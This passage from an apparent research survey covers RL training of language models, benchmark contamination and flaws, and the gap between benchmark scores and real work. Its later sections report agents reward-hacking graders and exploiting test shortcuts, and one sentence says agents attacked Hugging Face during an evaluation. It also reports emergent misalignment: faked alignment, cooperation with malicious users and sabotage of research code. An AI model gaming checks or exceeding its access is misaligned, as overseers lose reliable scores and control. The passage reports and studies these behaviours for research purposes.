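Yang found that success rates on two equally hard problems can move in opposite directions after training, whereas simple sharpening should make easy problems easier and hard problems harder. Before ProRL's training, the model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterward, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rose from 11% to 41%, while pass@128 fell from 100% to 50%.

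On average, hard problems became easier. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. These answers were complete and properly formatted. Even when given up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the model failed on most of these problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the losses. Training typically samples eight attempts per problem. A model that succeeds on one attempt in eight will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, since 1 − (7/8)^256 is practically 1. More training on such a problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it may reduce the variety of the model's solutions to other problems.

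In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During this period, the model kept improving on its training problems but not on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, though the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Chance could account for some of these successes. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might then solve it within the next 256 attempts without any training.

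Their stronger evidence comes from a run that trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Every update therefore made the sampled wrong answers less likely, and no correct solution was available to copy. Pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on both of the harder benchmarks. Their full method, which gives most weight to these problems, also avoids the usual losses, but its gains at 256 attempts are small:

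| Benchmark | Pass@1, untrained | Pass@1, full method | Pass@256, untrained | Pass@256, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. But when a method avoids those losses, its gains are mostly in pass@1. The exception is AIME, where the ten-point gain amounts to three questions.

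The longest test so far went to 4,096 attempts. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested each on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the untrained model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained to imitate given solutions (supervised fine-tuning) stayed ahead throughout.

### Is a new combination a new ability?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so it has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem in about a third of attempts. This would look like a new ability on pass@256, although the model could already do each step sometimes.

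*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving a model on sub-tasks it can already solve, until it can complete chains of them that were previously out of reach. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled test of a similar idea. The researchers first taught models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways, and then applied reinforcement learning.

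After reinforcement learning, models that knew only one strategy extended it from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but they improved only on the type of problem that the strategy suited. The model that knew both strategies learned when to use each. No model invented a strategy that was missing from its earlier training.

Smaller studies mostly support the sharpening explanation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, which is unsurprising because it was already right on about a quarter of single attempts. The same study found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training, in addition to a much larger effect from formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*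 (2026) reports that training changed which outputs a model was more likely to produce but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that new behaviour may appear near the edge of what a model can already do. That seems about right, given that most of these experiments show a large gain in pass@1 but a small gain or a loss at hundreds of attempts. However, the models are mostly small and the tasks mostly mathematical. Self-play may do better when it supplies intermediate problems that lead towards those the solver always fails. In Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, this raised the estimated ceiling above that of reinforcement learning alone.

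Greater reliability is still valuable. Most users ask a question once, and an agent that deletes the wrong file can't always try again.

### Higher scores from wrong rewards

Some gains seem to have little to do with what the training was meant to teach. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), random or incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores in Qwen models, sometimes by as much as true rewards did, but did not do the same in other model families. A random reward does not indicate which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on what the model had already learned. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced such gains to contamination, which would mean training helped the models recall test answers.

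Rahman and colleagues found a related effect when they trained models on sets of only eight problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points on MATH-500 from mathematics problems and 32.3 from science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.0 points from graph puzzles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, 10.8 points from mathematics and 7.3 from science.

The researchers interpret this as transfer of general reasoning patterns, which Qwen can learn from a few examples because of its pretraining. But if science problems improve mathematics as much as mathematics problems do, the model may have learned mainly how to finish an answer and format it as required. Contamination could also contribute, since MATH-500 is an old and widely copied test. Only fresh questions and a better baseline would distinguish these explanations.

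Qwen's tolerance of wrong rewards also has limits. Its performance on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, suffered once half of the labels were wrong, as did Llama's performance in mathematics. Llama's training reward hardly changed as the labels got worse, which suggests that it was memorising them. Success only on Qwen and only in mathematics is therefore rather weak evidence for a method.

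### Baselines that never finish

Before reinforcement learning, a model can score badly because it doesn't stop writing. In Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the 8,000-token limit without finishing in 78% of attempts. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning finished nearly every time. They led the original by 42 and 26 points with one attempt, and by 29 and 38 points with 128. Much of this lead may come from the trained models having learned to stop, even though a lead that lasts through 128 attempts is also what we would expect from new ability.

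Reported gains also depend on the rule for reading answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, the untrained model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gain from short training to following instructions and presenting answers properly. Chandak and colleagues (2025), cited by Rahman and colleagues, also warn that understated baselines may inflate the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning. In self-play, for example, R-Zero's gain on MMLU-Pro mostly disappeared when other researchers measured a higher starting score.

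### Small tests and single runs

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, standard GRPO lowered pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two questions out of 30. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a single attempt at the contest has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

Sampling more answers to each question reduces the noise from individual attempts, but the score still depends on which 30 questions the organisers chose. Yang worked out how best to divide about a million attempts among problems to detect a small reversal. A test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model at each problem would detect it 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 attempts.

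Neither approach measures how much the result would vary between training runs. Qi and colleagues averaged over four random seeds, but the seeds changed only the sampled answers. Most of the self-play results in earlier sections also come from single training runs. Dineen and colleagues did repeat their runs, but their uncertainties were still as large as many published gains.

### Retesting Absolute Zero

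Most retests of self-play systems come from researchers promoting a rival method. Qi and colleagues had a less direct interest when they tested two released Absolute Zero models, although they compared them with their own self-training. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Absolute Zero | Absolute Zero, code version |
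|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 49.7 | 32.8 | 40.1 |
| Word problems with tables | 91.9 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| Knights and knaves | 18.1 | 5.1 | 8.5 |

The self-play models are well behind on every benchmark except MATH-500, and their MATH-500 scores come from the original paper. Absolute Zero roughly matches the instruction-tuned model on MATH-500 but trails it by 17 points on the hardest MATH problems, which is odd because both sets come from the same collection. It also scores below the 7% that random guessing would achieve on the logic puzzles. Differences in prompting or answer format probably explain some of the shortfall.

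Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled. Absolute Zero started from models without instruction tuning, and without those starting models' scores under the same conditions, the table doesn't measure how much self-play added. It still suggests that the gains are less robust to a change of test than the original averages imply. Qi and colleagues' own self-training did only a little better. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, it gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on the four mathematics benchmarks and lost half a point on the logic puzzles.

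### Controls that separate the explanations

No single test distinguishes new ability from sharpening and from every kind of artefact, but five controls together would come close:

- Train models from several families. An effect that appears only in Qwen probably depends on its pretraining.
- Use tests written after training. The questions must be newer than the base model's pretraining data, since removing overlap with the later training set doesn't show that the base model never saw them. Freshly generated puzzles also work if they are hard to guess.
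- Give the untrained model a fair chance, with a suitable prompt, worked examples if it needs them, and enough tokens to finish. Reporting how often each model fails to finish or gives an unreadable answer would expose many false gains.
- Report pass@k curves for both models on the same questions, preferably a thousand or more, and read some of the rare successes to check that the reasoning is sound.
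- Train another copy of the model on human-written data with equal compute. The self-play budget should include the proposer's work and the tasks that the filter rejects, which made up most of the online-shop drafts in Self-Challenging Agents.

Unlike the other four, the comparison with human data tests whether a model learns at least as much from self-play as it would from an equally long run on ordinary problems. A model can gain real ability during self-play and still fail this test. Self-play SWE-RL passed a version of it.

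## How do training objectives take on the shape of benchmarks, and what do agents learn from them?

A benchmark can shape a model's training even if none of its questions leak. Developers can write practice tasks in its format, copy its grading method, and keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software agents, is easy to imitate. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a real bug report from a public repository with some tests that fail until someone fixes the bug and others that pass both before and after the fix. Anyone with a repository and its change history can produce more tasks like this, and a program can grade them, so the format suits training as well as testing.

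### From test to training task

Companies that build environments use the term for the software an agent acts in, which usually comes with tasks and a grader. For an article published by the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. They compare their first example of an environment, a code repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, to the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 to 20 times. Prime Intellect, which hosts environments, has offered bounties for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks.

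Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that people designing reinforcement learning "take inspiration from the evals" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He thinks they do this inadvertently, because they want a new model to look good on release and so ask what training would help with the tests. He suggested that this, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do well on hard tests but still make basic mistakes in use. Patel replied that the researchers might then be the ones who are really reward hacking.

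Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, makes a stronger claim in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He writes that teams at the laboratories "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks, because a benchmark already has the checkable answers that RLVR needs. Both remarks are informed opinions rather than measurements, and Sutskever introduced his account of the companies' environment teams with "from what I hear". No developer seems to have replied publicly to either of them. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, but it was describing leaked problems rather than training tasks that resemble the benchmark.

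Sellers of training data advertise that their tasks resemble benchmarks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, a sales page, offers repository tasks that are "compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and promises "published gains on public benchmarks". Some customers can train on a full data set first and pay only if it improves the metrics they care about. Surge AI doesn't specify those metrics, which might be a laboratory's private ones, and the page doesn't show what laboratories order. Still, a seller who is paid when a score rises has a reason to make the tasks resemble the test.

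The same software can also serve both training and evaluation. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* lists 23 sets of tasks available through a single interface. They include the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, as well as much larger sets such as SWE-smith, which has 83,519 tasks. This makes it convenient to train in the format of the test, though it doesn't mean that anyone trains on the benchmarks themselves.

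A benchmark can influence a model that never trains on similar tasks, because developers use scores to make decisions. According to the RLHF Book lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, every training decision in the accompanying course, from the data mix to the checkpoint that ships, is based on benchmark scores. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints passes at most four bits of information from the test to the model, far less than training on the answers would, but large projects involve many such choices.

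Decisions that are made often need quick tests. Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* describes a 100-task substitute for Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. The substitute runs 2.6 to 8 times faster than the full test, and its scores correlate with the full test's at 0.911.

None of this shows how much of any model's training imitates benchmarks. Barber and Denain's interviewees also described a move away from simple SWE-bench-style tasks towards environments with issue trackers and code editors, like those programmers use. But the grading has changed less than the environments, since many of these tasks have no clear measure of success beyond passing the tests.

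### Self-play has human designers too

Self-play removes the need for people to write individual tasks, but they still choose the task format, how tasks are filtered and how the model is evaluated. In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues convert each valid bug into a task formatted like SWE-bench's, with the same two groups of tests, and then evaluate the model on SWE-bench. The benchmark's bug reports in English were new to the solver, but it had already trained with the same kind of grading.

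People also shape systems that don't use software tests. The prompts for R-Zero and Explorer-Zero specify what kind of task to write, and researchers choose settings such as the strength of vocabulary dropout based on scores on the benchmarks they report.

Self-play may also make a gap in the grader more damaging, because a proposer can learn to write more faulty tasks, whereas the number in a fixed task set doesn't grow.

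### What an incomplete test rewards

Suppose a shop wants to give a 10% discount on orders of ten items or more, but its program never applies the discount. The tests check an order of twelve items, which should get the discount, and an order of three, which shouldn't. A careless patch gives the discount only on orders of more than ten items. It passes both tests but charges full price for an order of exactly ten.

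Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Two are correct, two contain this mistake, and four fail the tests. Half the attempts pass, so GRPO gives all four passing patches an advantage of +1 and reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correct solution. If the developer adds a test with ten items, only the two correct patches pass. Their advantage rises to +1.73, and the patches with the mistake get −0.58.

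Tests can also be too strict. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another task, the original change fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. A model trained on many such tasks earns its reward partly by guessing or remembering what the original programmer did.

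Environment builders know about these problems. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes many rounds of revision. Builders also have a financial reason to care. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but Mechanize, another company in the field, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task can waste more in computing than its purchase price.

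### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove bad tasks from SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. In February 2026, it reported that many of these still had serious flaws and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after a similar audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

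| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that models often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Flawed tasks found | 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of those examined | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

OpenAI's 59.4% figure covers only problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests can cause a model to fail, so the figure isn't an estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. If all the other problems were sound, the share for the whole set would be 16.4%. That is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated, though Epoch AI notes that such figures depend on how strictly reviewers define an invalid task.

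Most of the flaws found in SWE-bench Verified cause tests to reject correct work. Of the 138 problems audited, about 49 had tests that demanded a particular implementation, and about 26 had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. An audit of failures is likely to miss tests that accept wrong patches, because those tests tend to make a problem look solved. Epoch AI points out that code can pass all the tests and still introduce new bugs, which would make the scores too high.

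The SWE-Bench Pro audit found tests that accept incomplete fixes. Engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged, so neither would have found faults in the tasks it missed.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top score means passing 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Even if these included all 30 tasks with overly lenient tests, at least 26 others had hidden or misleading requirements. A model can meet such requirements by following the repository's conventions, guessing well or remembering the original change.

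In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized some of the benchmark. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one included details from the software's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorization with SWE-Bench Pro.

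The faults come largely from the source material. Programmers write tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than to define what any acceptable solution must do. Training environments made from the same kind of material probably have similar faults unless their builders fix them. The evidence for Self-play SWE-RL also comes from both benchmarks. A task that every model fails can't account for that system's 10.4-point gain, but the flaws make it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better code repair and how much from better guesses about what the tests check.

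### Goodhart's law and its limits

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen in training because optimisation searches for the highest proxy scores, and a proxy that tracks the real goal well in ordinary cases may track it badly in the cases this search finds.

Suppose developers choose among candidate models by a score U = V + E, where V is true quality and E is the error in the score. If V and E are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of any advantage in U is real. The true quality of the top scorer will be about 1.1 above average with 10 candidates and about 2.3 above average with 1,000. The winner's score exaggerates its quality, but choosing from more candidates still produces a better model on average.

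Now suppose that a flaw in the test adds 5 points to the scores of 1% of candidates. The best-scoring of 10 candidates is then on average about 1.0 above the mean in true quality, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is only about 1.1 above it. The larger search gains so little because it mostly finds models that benefit from the flaw. Yet the correlation between score and quality across all candidates falls only from 0.71 to 0.67. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.911 between a short test and a full one is good evidence that the short test can compare existing models, but weaker evidence that it will stay reliable after thousands of decisions based on it.

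A proxy can remain useful under optimisation if its errors have no long tail, if the search is limited, or if developers use an independent measure to decide when to stop. Goodhart's law does not mean that a flawed reward always makes a model worse. In many of the experiments with self-generated rewards, accuracy rose for hundreds of training steps before it fell.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

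*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training on a flawed verifier does harm. It sorts responses into correct ones, wrong ones the verifier rejects, and wrong ones the verifier accepts. It calls an accepted wrong response a hack, whether or not the model did anything that looks like cheating. If p is the share of responses the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks, then the share of correct responses is p(1 − q).

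The reward is p, so it can rise while correctness falls. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 25% to 60%, correctness falls from 30% to 24%. In general, correctness is falling whenever

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ,

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses.

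Whether the hacked share grows depends on how the different kinds of response are related inside the model. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the parameters must move to make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The hacked share grows if

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because hacks account for more of the reward when they are more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses.

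In the simplest case, the model has one response of each kind and can adjust each independently. The two terms are then −1 and 2q, so the hacked share grows only if the accepted responses already include more hacks than correct responses. Real models are less safe because their responses share parameters, so training on correct answers can also make hacks more likely.

In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell throughout training when hacks made up half of the accepted responses at the start. When hacks made up 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. So training with a flawed verifier can still improve correctness if correct answers are much more common than hacks at the start, though the threshold depends on the model.

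They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made hacking easy by including hacks in 30% of the earlier training examples and putting a misleading hint in every prompt. The experiment therefore shows how complete the failure can be, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

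Monitoring the reward could not have revealed the problem, because a training record contains prompts, responses and the verifier's verdicts, and it would look the same if the accepted answers were all correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, without other information about correctness, no method can reliably detect hacks, and any method guaranteed to reduce them also risks losing correct answers.

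Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses for true correctness and use the results to push the model away from hacks. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of the test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. This is encouraging, because it is easier for a developer to check a sample carefully than to check everything. But hacks in real software are more varied than those in this task, which were so alike that one could learn a lot about the rest by auditing a few.

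The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which the SWE-bench audits contradict. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, training may make them rarer, and total correctness can fall even as hacks decline.

### Random errors and systematic ones

These results seem to conflict with evidence that models can learn even when many rewards are wrong. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. In *Survive or Collapse*, a model learned almost as well when the data gate let through one in five faulty programs, but collapsed when it let through two in five.

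The difference is mostly between random and systematic error. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and misses a fraction m of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average, and a wrong one earns f. The advantage of being right is

(1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m.

If a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The reward signal is noisier than with a perfect verifier and only 60% as strong, but on average it still favors right answers. It favors wrong answers only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

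Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers because they share a feature that its tests miss. Before training, it accepts as many wrong answers as the random verifier. But these wrong answers always earn a reward of 1, as right answers do, and training can make them more common. The share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts may then rise from 20% towards 100%, so its error rate before training is a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

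A test suite's errors are systematic, since a wrong patch that passes once will pass every time. Each label that Rahman and colleagues corrupted also rewarded the same wrong answer every time, but that answer differed from question to question, so no single habit would have earned the reward on all of them. Their result therefore isn't much reassurance about a grader that misses the same kind of error in thousands of tasks.

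Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how a one-sided check can teach a model to bluff. They ask a model whether a small program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. Or it can answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because they show only that a program is wrong. Their reward pays b for every "correct" verdict and r for a confirmed bug. If a fraction p of the model's bug reports hold up, then on a buggy program an honest attempt pays more on average only if

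pr/b > 1.

For one coding model, p was 0.735 before training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". If the two rewards had been equal, bluffing would have been the better choice. In tests with two coding models, and in tests on logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above the threshold collapsed. Setting the reward for bugs too high caused the opposite error. At three times the threshold, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

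They also compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded bug reports at random, with the same average reward at the start. On logic puzzles just below the threshold, with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest at first and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles. All four trained with the lottery collapsed. The checker gave better reports more reward, so the model had a reason to improve, whereas the lottery's reward didn't depend on the quality of the reports. Training can thus tolerate a noisy reward much better when the reward still depends on the quality of the work.

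### Do agents learn to satisfy the grader?

The evidence on this mostly concerns commercial agents, which aren't known to have trained by self-play. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecBench, a benchmark built to measure reward hacking in coding agents. The agent can see one set of tests, while a second, hidden set combines several requirements. The visible tests might check that a program can sort a list and that it can remove duplicates, and the hidden tests that it can do both to the same list. SpecBench treats the gap between the two scores as a sign of reward hacking, though some of the gap may arise because combining features is harder than building each alone.

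Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 existing benchmarks. They looked for three things in each record: a shortcut that the benchmark left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader as a result. Where they could, they also measured the inflation,

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

which compares the score obtained through the shortcut with the score on the same task without it. They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of the records for Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. In the paired comparisons, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 would be the difference between no credit and full credit if scores run from 0 to 1.

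These are headline figures for two of the fifteen benchmarks. A language model made the initial judgements, which Shao and colleagues then checked against the logs. Their definition of a shortcut is also broad. It includes a case in which an agent got full marks by submitting a published solution to a sorting problem. This broke no rule, but the score measured knowledge of the literature instead of the ability to find a solution.

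Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts that involved cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

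The way cheating is scored can change a model's estimated horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 50-hour tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The estimated horizon would be below 50 hours under the first rule, at 50 hours under the second and above 50 hours under the third.

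In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing its answers.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

An agent that learns to game its tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and then trained it on a selection of the company's real coding environments. As expected, the model learned to exploit the graders. It also began misbehaving in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims, and attempting to sabotage research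 code.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat-style tests, which resembled its training prompts, but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. A developer who tested only in chat would have missed the problem.

More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking. The most unusual remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompts present reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the graders, but this no longer led to other misbehaviour. One interpretation is that a model generalises from what its actions imply about it. A model that learns to exploit a grader against the rules may also become more likely to break other rules, but exploiting a grader with the prompt's permission doesn't teach it to break rules.

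The researchers chose environments they knew a model could exploit and gave it the relevant knowledge, so the study shows that reward hacking can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training. The study also did not involve self-play. Inoculation prompting does not stop the hacking itself, so developers who use it still need graders that recognise wrong work.

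## How far do benchmark scores predict work in real environments?

An agent that never exploits a grader can still do worse at real work than its benchmark scores suggest. People describe tasks less carefully than benchmark designers do, and their computers contain files that the agent shouldn't touch. Several studies from 2026 measure the size of this gap, mostly in commercial and open-weight models whose developers disclose little about the training. The results therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from self-play.

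### Requests as people write them

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions gave so little detail. The rest also explained things like how to reproduce the bug or what the program should do instead.

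They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests and gave both versions to seven models. Every model scored lower on the rewritten versions, losing 4.0 to 8.0 points, or 10.3% to 16.2% of its original score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest of the seven, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%.

Most of the loss on bug fixes came from removing the description of the desired behaviour, which lowered four models' scores by 8.0 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, which could be chance. Casual wording made no consistent difference.

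Some of this loss may come from ambiguous requests rather than poor code repair. Suppose a user writes that a program crashes on empty input and asks for a fix. Returning an empty result and showing an error message are both reasonable, but the benchmark's original tests may accept only one. A real user could correct the wrong choice with one more sentence, whereas the agents in this experiment had to finish without further messages. The rewritten tasks therefore measure how well an agent guesses what the user wants as well as how well it repairs code.

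The models' ranking changed less than their scores did. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, and the other six kept their relative order. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained a statistically significant 3.7 points on Qwen3.7 Plus, one of the models it overtook, but the scores they list imply a gain of only 1.5 points. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.98, or 0.94 without the weakest model.

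If some developers had fitted their models closely to SWE-bench's detailed bug reports, we might expect those models to lose much more than the others. None of the seven did, but they could all depend on that detail to a similar degree. The comparison also left out the strongest coding models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at inferring what a user leaves out.

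Real requests can also contain mistakes. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 437 tasks in web search, data analysis and tool use, some with deliberate complications. In one search task, a user wants to identify an anime series but misremembers some of the plot, so the agent has to work out which details to ignore. The researchers tested two models on subsets of the tasks with and without each complication. The figures are success rates, in percent, averaged over three attempts per task.

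| Complication | GPT-5, without | GPT-5, with | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key information is buried in files | 61.67 | 49.60 | 33.33 | 18.67 |
| The agent has to find the right tools itself | 53.57 | 46.78 | 33.33 | 26.90 |
| The request contains false details | 48.15 | 40.74 | 27.78 | 25.00 |

Each complication lowered GPT-5's score by 13% to 20%, which is similar to or slightly more than the drop bare requests caused in the coding models. A real task may have all three complications at once. If their effects multiplied, GPT-5 would succeed about 41% less often, but the experiment tested each complication only on its own. Both models date from 2025, so the drops may be larger or smaller for newer models.

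Users also need an agent to succeed reliably. When Xi and colleagues ran two open models repeatedly on 100 tasks, the share of tasks solved at least once rose with the number of attempts, but the share solved on every attempt fell sharply. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it will succeed on all five only about a third of the time. The second figure matters more to someone who delegates the same job every morning.

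### Tasks from recorded work

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 80,870 recordings of command-line sessions that developers had shared online. Language models inferred what each developer was trying to do, rebuilt the software environment and wrote tests for the result. This produced 1,530 usable tasks, and the researchers checked 200 by hand for the main evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 62.5%.

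The correlation between these scores and the models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was only 0.20. This is limited evidence that Terminal-Bench is nearly useless for predicting which model is better at the recorded tasks, because the figure is based on eight models and the two sets of scores come from different conditions. Chu and colleagues used Terminal-Bench scores reported by the models' developers, and some of these came from a different harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory management.

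| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Harness and reasoning effort for that score | TerminalWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.7 | Codex CLI, extra high | 53.5 |
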